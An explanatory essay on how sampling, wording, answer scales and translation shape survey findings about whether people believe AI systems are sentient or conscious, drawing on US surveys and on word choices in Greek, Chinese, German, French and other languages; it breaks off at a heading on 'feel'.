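# Sampling, translation and measurement in surveys of beliefs about AI sentience

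## What these surveys ask, and why the sample and the language matter

Researchers who survey beliefs about AI sentience ask people whether AI systems are conscious, whether they can feel anything, and how humans ought to treat them. Public interest rose sharply in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and lost his job. It rose again after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. Researchers have surveyed mostly Americans, mostly in English. Whether the answers hold for anyone else depends on who answered, what the key words mean in other languages, and how people in different places use an answer scale.

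### The questions

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), a recurring survey of US adults, contains all the main kinds of question. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported its results for 2021 and 2023 in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some robots or AIs then in existence were sentient, 42.2% said that none were, and 39.0% were not sure. When asked whether an AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes. Other questions were about particular mental capacities. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how far current AIs think analytically (67.1 on average) and have feelings (36.5).

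On how AIs should be treated, 71.1% of respondents agreed that sentient robots and AIs deserve respect, and 37.7% supported giving them legal rights. These statements are conditional on sentience, so a respondent can agree with both while thinking that no machine is sentient or ever will be.

Other researchers ask these questions differently. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 and asked some of them how likely AI systems were to have subjective experience by specific dates. The public's median estimate was 5% that some AI system already had it and 60% that one would by 2100. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, showed 975 Americans pictures and short descriptions of entities from a list of 26, including ChatGPT, a rock and an ant, and asked to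 what extent each could "experience physical or emotional pain".

In surveys of Americans taken about a year apart, 18.8% answered yes to one question, the median probability given for another was 5%, and the average feelings rating was 36.5, but none of these figures can be converted into another.

### The terms, and what the answers are about

Philosophers call a state or an entity phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in that state or to be that entity. For example, there is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a cup. Sentience is the narrower capacity for feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pleasure and pain. A machine that had visual experiences but no good or bad feelings would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient.

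Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term. They defined it for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and gave perceiving and feeling as examples. AIMS defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". A person who thinks that a robot sees but cannot suffer should therefore say that it has subjective experience but not sentience. Dreksler and colleagues warn that emphasising pleasure and pain may make respondents more sceptical, and that lay people may not share specialists' concepts.

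Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean the mental capacities that people attribute to an entity, whether or not it has them. "Moral standing" is the degree to which people think an entity's interests count for their own sake. "Moral status" usually refers to whether those interests actually count.

All of these surveys measure beliefs about whether AIs are sentient. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) separates these beliefs from the facts in a table, with rows for whether society views AIs as sentient and columns for whether they are. A society that views AIs as sentient when they are not has made a false positive, and one that fails to recognize sentient AIs has made a false negative. A good survey can show which row a country is in, but surveying more people can't show whether AIs are sentient.

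### Perceived agency and perceived experience

The standard account of what people attribute when they attribute a mind comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). They collected 2,399 completed web surveys from 2,040 people. In most surveys, respondents judged which of two characters had more of a particular mental capacity, one of 18 that included hunger, fear, planning and self-control. In the rest, they made one of six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more. Each survey covered all 78 pairings of 13 characters, and respondents answered on a five-point scale. The characters included a fetus, a baby, a grown man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

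Averaging the answers on capacities gives a table with 13 rows, one per character, and 18 columns, one per capacity. Factor analysis shrinks such a table. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on pain and fear, those three columns carry nearly the same information, and a single scale could stand in for them. The procedure uses the correlations between all the columns to find a small number of underlying scales, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations. Factors are latent variables, which means researchers infer them from the pattern of answers rather than observing them directly. Each capacity has a loading on each factor, a number that is close to 1 when the two rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are nearly unrelated. Researchers name each factor themselves, based on which capacities load on it.

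Two factors were enough to summarise the ratings. Hunger loaded .97 on the first and .15 on the second. Fear, pain and pleasure followed the same pattern, and Gray and colleagues called this first factor Experience. Self-control loaded .18 on Experience and .97 on the second factor, which they called Agency and which also included morality, memory and planning. This is why research on AI now commonly refers to perceived experience, the capacity to feel, and perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. They rated the robot Kismet moderate on agency and, according to Ladak and colleagues' summary, about the same as a dead person on experience.

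The two factors also correlated with different moral judgements. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated .82 with agency and .22 with experience. Ratings of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. So researchers who care about the moral standing of AI pay most attention to the questions about feeling.

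"Consciousness" loaded almost equally on Experience (.71) and Agency (.69), perhaps because Gray and colleagues had described it to respondents as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". Someone who says that an AI is conscious may therefore mean that it feels, that it is alert and capable, or some mixture of the two.

The two-factor result deserves some caution. The paper attributes 88% of the variance to Experience and 8% to Agency, but those shares appear to describe the solution before rotation, the step that turns the axes so that each capacity loads mainly on one of them. Squaring and adding the loadings in the supplement gives each factor about 48%. If so, one factor, roughly "how much mind", explained most of the variance before rotation. Other researchers have since proposed models with one, three and five dimensions, although the two-factor structure reappeared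 in later work on robots. The analysis also rests on average scores for 13 characters, only one of which was a machine.

### WEIRD samples

Gray and colleagues recruited respondents through links on psychology websites. The respondents were 30 years old on average; 78% were white and 70% Christian. Three years later, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, called such populations WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed studies that directly compared populations on visual illusions, fairness in economic games, spatial reasoning, moral reasoning and other matters. Populations often differed, and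 the WEIRD ones were frequently outliers. They concluded that WEIRD people may be among the worst to study when generalising about humans.

The imbalance has eased only a little. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) found that 59% of the samples in six leading psychology journals in 2024 were American. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu (2026) reports that 8.7% of participants in British Psychological Society journals from 2021 to 2023 came from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

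Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share a good deal of basic psychology, but they argue that nobody can tell which parts from samples this narrow. They do not rank populations from more to less WEIRD, and they take no position on what causes the differences. They also accept WEIRD-only samples for showing that something occurs at all. By that standard, an American survey can establish that some people think existing AIs are sentient, but not what share of humanity thinks so.

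"The Weirdest People in the World?" did not review beliefs about machines. It also left out traits that psychologists already expect to vary between societies, such as values and personality, and few of its findings rest on comparing average self-ratings, a kind of comparison with well-known problems. Surveys about AI sentience consist almost entirely of self-reports. The WEIRD argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that American results hold for people in general, but it does not justify taking a raw difference between two countries at face value.

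### Three ways a comparison can mislead

Two populations can believe exactly the same things about AI and still produce different survey results. For example, pollsters could report that 40% of adults in hypothetical country A and 60% in hypothetical country B say that AI is conscious, even though the belief is equally common in both.

The samples may not represent the two countries. Suppose that in both A and B, half of all adults use chatbots regularly, and that 70% of these users and 30% of everyone else think AI is conscious. The true figure is then 50% in each country. But if regular users make up a quarter of the sample in A and three quarters of the sample in B, the results are 40% and 60%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Pollsters usually balance their samples on traits such as age and sex, which doesn't directly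 correct for differences in chatbot use or religion. Such imbalances are a concern for online surveys. Petrutiu notes that people on crowdsourcing platforms tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than the populations they come from. If the platform reaches a broad public in one country and a small educated class in another, the comparison is partly between classes.

Even if both samples are perfect, a difference in wording can change the results. Suppose that in each country 40% of adults think that AI feels something, and another 20% think that it feels nothing but does keep track of its surroundings. The word for "conscious" in A's language implies inner feeling, so only the 40% say yes. The word in B's language also covers being awake and responsive, so both groups say yes, for a total of 60%. Some languages have no single word that covers what the English one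 does (a lexical gap), so the translator has to choose which part of the meaning to keep. A definition at the top of the page helps, but it has to be translated too. Similar problems can arise in experiments. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied to Henrich and colleagues that the varied results of economic games across cultures may reflect different interpretations of the situation rather than deep psychological differences.

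Finally, people may use the answer scale differently. Suppose surveys in countries A and B have sound samples and equivalent wording, and ask respondents how far they agree that AI is conscious. In both countries, 40% firmly believe it, 40% firmly reject it and 20% think "perhaps". The undecided 20% tick the midpoint in A, but "somewhat agree" in B, where people are more inclined to agree with any survey statement. The pollsters count everyone above the midpoint and get 40% in A and 60% in B. Psychologists call such habits response styles, and they have statistical tests for whether a set of questions works the same way in each group.

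Answer formats can change results substantially, even within one country. In the main 2023 wave of AIMS, Anthis and colleagues found that 23.8% of respondents said AI could never be sentient. When asked to guess how many years away sentient AI was, with "never" as an option but no "not sure", only 10.0% of the same people chose "never". The two questions differed in wording as well as answer options, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the sample and language were the same, and the 14-point gap is well outside the margin of about 3 points that the researchers give for their samples, which covers only random sampling error.

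These faults can also hide a real difference. If country B's sample contains too many chatbot users and B's word for "conscious" is stricter than country A's, the two countries can get the same result even if they truly differ by 20 points.

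## Surveys of Americans and other English speakers

Most of the widely quoted figures on belief in AI sentience come from a handful of surveys of US adults. They range from about one in five who say that some existing AI is sentient to two thirds who allow that ChatGPT might be conscious. Most of this gap comes from how researchers counted people who were unsure, so the results conflict much less than they seem to.

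### Who answered

AIMS has the largest samples. Anthis and colleagues surveyed 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, another 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplementary survey from May to July 2023. Nobody took part twice. The researchers recruited people from survey panels run by Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other companies. They used census figures to balance age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, and then weighted the answers by "raking". Raking gives some people's answers slightly more weight than others', adjusting for one trait after another until the weighted sample matches the census on all of them.

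Dreksler and colleagues and Ladak and colleagues both used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey of 410 Americans, also conducted through Prolific, in July and August 2024, with quotas for age and gender. It was a follow-up to the best-known study of the subject, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), which surveyed 300 US residents about 13 months earlier.

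Most of these researchers call their samples representative, although none set quotas for AI use. That could matter, since Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. But it isn't obvious which kind of exposure to AI to balance. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) found in the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that owning an AI or robotic device did not predict moral consideration for AIs, while reading and watching material about AI often did.

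Researchers also removed people who didn't seem to be paying attention. Ladak and colleagues dropped 133 of the 1,108 people who finished their survey, and Colombatto and colleagues dropped 90 of 500, nearly all because they failed simple memory questions during another task. Dropping these people makes the data cleaner, but those who remain may be more careful than the average American.

The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues were the only respondents recruited internationally. The team invited 10,550 people who had published in leading machine learning conferences and journals. Of the 9,407 whose invitations arrived, 582 (6.2%) took part. In the emails, the team said the survey was about AI but did not mention subjective experience, so people probably did not open it because of a special interest in machine consciousness. But 94% did not respond, and the researchers who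 did may be unusual in other ways.

### One in five, or most?

The "one in five" figure is the 18.8% who answered "yes" in 2023 when Anthis and colleagues asked, "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist ... are sentient?" The "not sure" option hardly affected the result. When another question asked how many years away sentient AI was, without offering that option, 20.0% answered that it already existed. In the supplementary survey, 10% thought that ChatGPT was sentient, according to Ladak and colleagues' summary.

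Colombatto and Fleming asked only about ChatGPT. Respondents rated from 1 to 100 how capable it was of phenomenal consciousness, where 1 meant that it clearly had no conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly did. A third chose 1. The researchers counted the remaining 67% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

That majority includes everyone who gave a rating of 2 or higher, so it combines people who think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious, but don't want to rule it out, with people who are sure that it is. In Colombatto and colleagues' 2024 sample, 42.7% chose the lowest rating for ChatGPT and 57.3% chose something higher. Counting the AIMS answers the same way gives a very similar figure for 2023, when 57.8% either said yes or were not sure. The near-match is partly luck, because AIMS asked about sentience in any AI and the other survey asked about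 consciousness in ChatGPT. But it shows how "one in five" and "most" can both describe the American public.

The follow-up study also gives a much better idea of what the people above the minimum believe. The median rating was 6 out of 100, but a minority gave high ratings, which raised the mean to 21.5. Dreksler and colleagues had found the same pattern two months earlier when they asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience. The public's median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.3%. The AI researchers were a little more sceptical, with a median of 1% and a mean of 12.5%. The typical respondent in both groups thought that AI was very unlikely to have experiences, but did not put the chance at zero.

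The share of respondents rating ChatGPT above the minimum fell from 67% to 57% in the roughly one year between the two surveys, but this may not reflect a trend. The drop is larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. However, Colombatto and colleagues had added a task in which respondents answered quiz questions with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and they note that this makes the surveys harder to compare. Respondents who did the task before rating ChatGPT gave it slightly higher ratings, so doing the task first probably doesn't explain the fall. The two samples may have contained different kinds of people.

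AIMS is better suited to measuring change because the researchers repeated the same questions with the same recruitment methods. Its results for 2021 to 2023 still differ by question. The average rating for whether current AIs have feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100, and the rating for analytical thinking rose from 62.7 to 67.1, both statistically significant increases. The share of people who said that some existing AI was sentient did not change significantly, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Answers to four questions on a 0–10 scale, including one on whether the average robot has consciousness, did not change significantly either.

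The figures given with dates here are from 2021 to 2024. They reflect what Americans thought of the AI systems of those years, and opinion may have changed a lot since.

### How far the wording and the answer options move the results

The word "sentient" can make a large difference to what Americans say about the treatment of AIs. In their main 2023 survey, Anthis and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements about "sentient robots/AIs". In a supplementary survey, they gave a new sample many of the same statements without the word "sentient". Agreement that physically damaging AIs without their consent is wrong fell from 65.1% to 46.2%, and support for legal rights fell from 37.7% to 26.8%. Support for campaigns against exploitation differed by only 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The supplementary survey also included more questions about the dangers of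 AI, which may have made respondents less sympathetic, so the word may not account for the whole difference.

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023), the report on the supplementary survey, reports agreement as a percentage of only the people who had an opinion. Of those people, 55.7% agreed that robots and AIs deserve respect. If, hypothetically, a fifth of respondents had ticked "no opinion", only about 45% of everyone asked would have agreed.

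Two surveys of Americans produced opposite results on whether to ban sentient AI. Anthis and colleagues found that 61.5% supported a global ban on developing it in their main 2023 AIMS survey, and 69.5% in the supplement. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues, who note the contrast with AIMS, asked about government bans on AI systems with subjective experience, and 31% of the public agreed while 41% disagreed. Opinion may have shifted, and Dreksler and colleagues' Prolific sample may differ from the commercial panels used for AIMS. The answer options also differed. AIMS respondents could choose one of three levels of agreement, one of three levels of disagreement, or "no opinion". Dreksler and colleagues offered a midpoint and "I don't know", and more than a quarter of the public took neither side, which made a majority much harder to reach.

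Dreksler and colleagues also tested the effect of question format. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, while others received a probability and named the year. Among the public, the fixed-date version produced the median of 60% for 2100, but the fixed-probability version produced a median year of 2075 for a 90% chance. The half of the sample that named years therefore looks far more confident than the other half.

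The probability version had no "never" option, and this probably explains much of the difference. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%. Someone who believes that cannot consistently name a year by which the chance of AI having it reaches 90%, because the most it can reach is 75%, but the question still required a year. The researchers warn that the missing option may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. But when they fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two versions in the year at which the chance reached 50%.

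Ratings of feeling vary just as much. In the AIMS supplement, respondents gave large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) an average of 31.9 out of 100 for having feelings. Ladak and colleagues averaged the answers to their matching questions about pain and pleasure. The 14 AI systems in their study scored between 4.9, for the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and 16.9, for a robot puppy called Jennie. All 14 scored lower than an ant, and ChatGPT's score did not differ significantly from a rock's.

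One likely reason is that each of Ladak and colleagues' respondents rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random. People who have just rated a chimpanzee and a plate can compare ChatGPT with them, and people who are asked only about AI may use the scale more loosely. That can't be the whole explanation, because Colombatto and colleagues' respondents rated no animals or objects and still gave ChatGPT an average of only 12.3 across ten states such as fear, happiness and hope. Perhaps people are more willing to say that a machine has "feelings" in general than that it has any particular feeling. Or perhaps the panels differed in how carefully people answered. Careless respondents who leave a slider near the middle raise a low average, and AIMS had one attention check where Ladak and colleagues had four. The surveys differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

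Average scores from surveys of Americans differ by 20 points when researchers change the items, the comparison set and the panel. Many readers would put a difference of that size down to culture if a translated survey in another country averaged 12 where AIMS had averaged 32.

### How "some possibility" became "most people"

Colombatto and Fleming's survey supports the fairly modest claim that about two thirds of a sample of 300 US residents would not say that ChatGPT clearly lacks conscious experiences. People overstated this claim as they repeated it.

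The first changes appear in the press announcement from Colombatto's own university, the University of Waterloo, headlined *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*, although respondents had answered on a scale, not yes or no. Its opening sentence says that two thirds of those surveyed think AI tools have "some degree of consciousness", which turns doubt about whether ChatGPT is conscious into belief that it is conscious to some extent. The scale invites this reading because a rating of 20 could mean "probably not" or "a little", but nothing in the data shows that respondents meant "a little". The announcement also quotes Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Further down, it says that the sample was 300 people in the US and leaves other countries to future research.

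Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further. It opens with the claim that most people believe large language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", but the survey's scale contained no comparison with humans. The headline attributes the belief to ChatGPT users, although the survey covered US residents in general and asked how often they used such tools. The body is again more accurate. It reports that 67% attributed the *possibility* of consciousness to ChatGPT, describes the scale as a measure of confidence, and mentions that the respondents were American.

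A reader who sees only the headline misses two qualifications, because it replaces "would not rule it out" with "believes" and "Americans" with "people". Academic papers sometimes lose one of these qualifications too. In their 2025 paper, Colombatto and colleagues keep the phrase "some possibility" when they describe the earlier result, but attribute the result to a representative sample of "the public" without saying which public. The abstract of a Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, correctly limits the result to US adults but describes them as attributing "at least some" consciousness to ChatGPT.

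### How American the evidence is

Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, measured this kind of imbalance in a neighbouring field, research on how people interact with robots. They reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference, covering 2006 to 2022. To compare countries of different sizes, they used a representativeness ratio:

ratio = (country's share of all participants) ÷ (country's share of world population)

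A ratio of 1 means that a country supplies participants in proportion to its population. A country with a ratio above 1 is over-represented, and one with a ratio below 1 is under-represented.

Suppose a field of research has 10,000 participants and the world has 8 billion people. A country of 400 million has 5% of the world's population. If it supplies 6,000 participants, or 60%, its ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. A country of 1.6 billion has 20% of the population. If it supplies 200 participants, or 2%, its ratio is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. Each person in the smaller country is then 120 times as likely to be a participant as each person in the larger one.

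Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality Seaborn and colleagues could count, 6,363 were American and 79% came from Western countries. The ratio of a country's share of participants to its share of the world's population was 14.95 for the United States and 8.15 for Japan, against 0.12 for China and 0.10 for India. Only 74 of the 827 studies reported nationality, and only 68 gave numbers for each country, so the American share among the rest could be higher or lower.

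A small country can also have a high ratio with few participants. The highest in the review was Ireland's, at 33.72, from 213 participants. In the invented field above, a country of 4 million people would reach a ratio of 20 with a single study of 100 participants. Large countries have a lower maximum ratio. The United States has a little over 4% of the world's population, so its ratio would be only about 24 even if every participant in every study were American. A ratio of 15 is therefore well over half of the maximum.

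The same arithmetic applies to the surveys of beliefs about AI. The table lists those described above and the Polish survey, which had 1,736 respondents from a national online panel.

| Survey | Respondents | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, three AIMS samples | 3,500 | United States |
| Ladak and colleagues | 975 | United States |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public sample | 825 | United States |
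| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 | United States |
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 | United States |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 | Poland |

Americans make up 6,010 of these 7,746 respondents, or 78%, which gives the United States a ratio of about 18. Poland's ratio is close to 50 because it has less than half a percent of the world's population. Every other country has a ratio of zero. The count excludes the 582 AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, because that sample was defined by profession rather than country.

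The table lists prominent surveys and shows that the most familiar figures rest on a narrow base. It is not a systematic audit like that of Seaborn and colleagues, who started from every paper at one conference and applied fixed rules for what to include. A similar search for surveys on AI consciousness would find other studies, including multinational polls, and would produce different ratios.

A ratio of this kind describes a whole literature. It doesn't show that any single American survey is bad, because every national survey scores the maximum for its own country. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis said at the outset that they wanted baseline data on US public opinion to follow over time, and a US sample is right for that purpose. It is also right for anyone who wants to know how American voters might react to a proposal for AI rights. The problem arises when a description of the survey omits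 the country. The subtitle of Dreksler and colleagues' paper, *What Do AI Researchers and the Public Believe?*, mentions only "the Public", though the paper's public sample was 825 Americans on Prolific.

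## Words for consciousness, sentience and experience in different languages

The American surveys depend on the English words "conscious", "sentient", "experience" and "feel". Each usually has several possible translations, most of which either leave out part of the English meaning or add something to it. The English words are also imprecise, so even a perfect translation would preserve some confusion.

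### "Consciousness" and "mind"

The word "consciousness" did not appear in English until the seventeenth century. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes takes the dates from the *Oxford English Dictionary* in *"—", yishi, duh, um in zavest*, an essay published in English in 1988 and later in Slovenian. The dictionary's first example of "conscious" meaning inwardly aware is from a sermon of 1620, and "consciousness" followed in 1678. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes still used "conscious" to describe two or more people who know the same fact.

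Wilkes compared English with classical Greek, Chinese and Croatian, and found a different gap in each. Greek has no general equivalent of either "mind" or "consciousness", which is why her title uses a dash for Greek. The closest Greek word to "mind" is *psyche*, but all living things, including grass, have *psyche*. Aristotle still wrote at length about dreams, pain, emotion, imagination and the five senses, although he took little interest in introspection.

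Tuominen, in *Problems with 'consciousness'*, agrees about Greek and shows how translators still introduce the English word into ancient texts. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, wrote that someone who sees "perceives that he is seeing". A 1979 English translation renders this as being "conscious" of seeing, which gives readers a modern idea that Alexander may not have had in mind. Survey translators can make the same kind of change, and respondents who see only one language can't detect it.

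The English words "consciousness" and "conscience" both come from the Latin *conscientia*, but the Romance languages mostly use one word for both meanings: *conscience* in French, *coscienza* in Italian and *conciencia* in Spanish. A French respondent who reads "L'IA a-t-elle une conscience ?" could reasonably think the question is whether AI can tell right from wrong. "L'IA est-elle consciente ?" is a better translation of "Is AI conscious?", even though both look correct, because respondents are unlikely to read the adjective in a moral sense.

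The choice of word could change which mental capacity people rate. In Gray and colleagues' study, morality belonged to the Agency factor, while "consciousness" fell between Agency and Experience. If French respondents take *conscience* in its moral sense, their ratings would probably move towards Agency, and a researcher might mistake this for a difference in beliefs about machine minds.

In Chinese, Wilkes thought that "mind" was fairly easy to translate, with *xīn* (literally "heart") or *jīngshén* ("spirit"). "Consciousness" was harder. The nearest word is *yìshí*, and both of its parts originally had to do with knowing and remembering. Wilkes knew almost no Chinese and relied on native speakers, especially the philosopher Qiu Renzong, who distinguished three modern uses:

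- the opposite of matter, which takes in sensation, perception, concepts, judgement and inference, and even emotion, will and personality;
- in psychology, the highest level of mental development, which depends on language and belongs only to humans;
- awareness or realisation of something.

Suppose a Chinese survey contains the statement "ChatGPT has *yìshí*". A respondent with the first sense in mind could agree because ChatGPT makes judgements and draws inferences. The second sense excludes dogs because they have no language, but it is unclear whether it includes ChatGPT, which is fluent but not human. In the third sense, ChatGPT only needs to be aware of something, and some people will say that of any program that keeps track of a conversation. None of the three is the philosopher's idea that there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. Respondents might still take the statement that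 way, though we can't tell how many would from one scholar's account from the 1980s. Chinese students do learn the first sense at school, in the Marxist formula that matter determines *yìshí*.

Japanese has the same compound, pronounced *ishiki*, but its everyday uses differ. Someone who faints loses *ishiki*, much as in English. But a person whose *ishiki* is "high" (*ishiki ga takai*) is keen and well informed, perhaps about their career or the environment, and people often say it with some irony. A Japanese scale running from low to high consciousness would sound uncomfortably like this idiom.

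Croatian has an ordinary word for "consciousness", *svijest*, but "mind" is harder to translate. One psychologist assured Wilkes that *um* was an exact match. Two philosophers found *um* too intellectual and preferred *duh*, though they admitted that it wasn't quite right either, and Wilkes thought it too spiritual. A medium-sized English–Croatian dictionary listed at least ten words for "mind". Disagreement among three educated native speakers is weak evidence about Croatian in general, but a research team that hires one translator faces roughly the same problem.

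The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*, argues that "mind" is peculiar to modern English. English speakers associate it with thinking and knowing, so a "good mind" is good at both. She cites Carsten Levisen, who found that the closest Danish word, *sind*, has more to do with identity and deep feeling. A person near the border can have a Danish or a German *sind*. A *sind* can also be light or dark, but not brilliant. In Trinidad Creole, which took the word *mine* from English "mind", someone with a "good mine" is above all a good person.

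A question about whether AI has a "mind" would therefore be about intelligence in English but about something closer to character in Trinidad. Researchers who study mind perception partly avoid this problem by asking about separate capacities, such as planning or feeling pain, but they still have to translate the names of those capacities.

### "Experience"

Many survey researchers use "experience" to explain the harder words. It appears in the AIMS definition of sentience ("positive and negative experiences") and in Dreksler and colleagues' definition of subjective experience, so translators need a word for it even when the question doesn't use it.

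Wierzbicka (2006), in *"Experience" in John Searle's account of the mind*, argues that translators often cannot translate the English word "experience" without distortion, even into other European languages. She attributes this to a characteristically "Anglo" way of looking at human life. This cultural explanation is much harder to establish than the mismatch, and only the mismatch matters for a questionnaire.

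German has two common nouns for "experience". *Erfahrung* is knowledge gained from dealing with things, such as a carpenter has after twenty years in the trade. An *Erlebnis* is something a person lives through, often a memorable event such as a first flight. Using *Erfahrungen* in the AIMS definition brings it closer to learning from good and bad outcomes, which some respondents will think AI systems already do. *Erlebnisse* fits inner life better, but suggests notable events more than minor sensations such as a mild toothache. German academics often use a third noun, *Erleben*, for the flow of inner life, but it sounds technical. In French, *expérience* can also mean a scientific experiment.

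English speakers do not usually mean by "experience" what philosophers mean by it. Sytsma and Fischer (2023), in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, tested the common assumption that the word is the everyday name for phenomenal consciousness. They drew 100 random examples of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic part of a billion-word collection of American English, its academic part, and articles in ten leading philosophy journals. Both researchers independently sorted all 600 passages by meaning, using categories taken mostly from dictionaries. They agreed on the main category 93% of the time, discussed the rest, and dropped two duplicates and ten passages that remained ambiguous.

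The table shows how often the word was a noun for a mental state or episode, the category that would include phenomenal consciousness.

| Where the passages came from | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic American English | 3 of 98 | 2 of 97 |
| Academic writing | 13 of 100 | 5 of 96 |
| Philosophy journals | 35 of 100 | 73 of 97 |
| Philosophy of mind articles within those journals | 19 of 29 | 37 of 43 |

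The five non-academic cases were also partly academic, and included a quotation from a psychiatrist, an article by a Yale professor and a discussion of a philosopher's work on near-death experiences. In the other passages, people mostly used "experience" for knowledge and skill ("work a couple years to get experience") or for events that affected someone. The plural "experiences" almost always referred to events.

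People may understand a use of a word that they rarely write. Americans have more reason to write about job experience than about what it is like to see red, and examples in a survey question can point them to the rarer meaning. AIMS gave the examples "happiness and suffering", which make it hard to read "experiences" as job skills. Sytsma had also already argued that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept, and the passages were long enough (about 250 words) that a coder could often have guessed their source. But with 5 cases out of 195, a few coding errors would hardly change the result.

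The result is weaker for the verb "experience", which Ladak and colleagues used when they asked whether entities could "experience physical or emotional pain". Four of the six reference works that Sytsma and Fischer consulted list "feel an emotion or sensation", or something close to it, as an ordinary sense of the verb. Only 12 of the 195 non-academic passages used "experience" as a verb, and 3 of those emphasised a mental state. "Can it experience pain?" is therefore probably clear enough to most Americans, but "Does it have subjective experience?" is riskier because it relies on a noun that they normally use for something else.

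### "Sentience"

The European Union has had to translate "sentient beings" into each of its official languages. Compassion in World Farming's *The Lisbon Treaty recognising animal sentience* (2009) recounts how animal sentience entered a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997 and the main body of EU law in December 2009. It is now in Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the European Union (2016) publishes in 24 languages. The English text requires governments to pay full regard to the welfare of animals "since animals are sentient beings".

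Professional translators have handled the same phrase differently in three other versions. The German comes from the European Union's *Vertrag über die Arbeitsweise der Europäischen Union*, the French from Di Conceto (2021) and the Italian from Molinaro (2022).

| Language | Phrase in Article 13 | Literal meaning | What else the key word suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | since animals are sentient beings | | little; it is a learned word |
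| German | als fühlende Wesen | as feeling beings | the ordinary verb for feeling an emotion, a pain or a surface |
| French | en tant qu'êtres sensibles | as sensitive beings | a tender-hearted person, sore skin, a responsive instrument |
| Italian | in quanto esseri senzienti | as sentient beings | little; it is a learned word |

A treaty shows what counts as a correct translation where mistakes have legal consequences, so a pollster could use it to defend both the German word, which a child understands, and the Italian one, which many adults have to think about. But a treaty doesn't record how ordinary people talk, and the drafters of this one were thinking about farm animals, which everyone already knows to be alive.

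Some writers have since adopted a noun that resembles the English one. Sobbrio uses *senzienza* for the sentience of animals in Italian, and *sentience* has gained ground among French writers on animal welfare. So a French team translating the AIMS question about whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient would have at least two defensible choices:

1. "Certains robots ou certaines IA d'aujourd'hui sont-ils **sensibles** ?"
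2. "Certains robots ou certaines IA d'aujourd'hui sont-ils doués de **sentience** ?"

The first wording uses the treaty's term, *sensible*, which everyone knows. But French speakers also call a microphone or a set of scales *sensible* when it responds to small changes. Someone who has seen a robot arm stop at a light touch can answer yes without thinking that the robot feels anything. Another respondent may take the word to mean emotionally sensitive, like a friend who cries at films, and answer no for a machine that they think might well feel pain. Their answers may differ only because they understood the question differently.

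The second version avoids both misunderstandings, but it uses a word that many respondents have never seen. Those who know it have probably come across it in arguments about animals, and may be unusually sympathetic to the moral case. The rest would have to guess, or choose "not sure", as many Americans did in the English-language AIMS survey.

Adding the AIMS definition to either version would bring back the problem of translating "experiences". Translating back into English might not help, because both versions could come back as "sentient".

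### "Feel"

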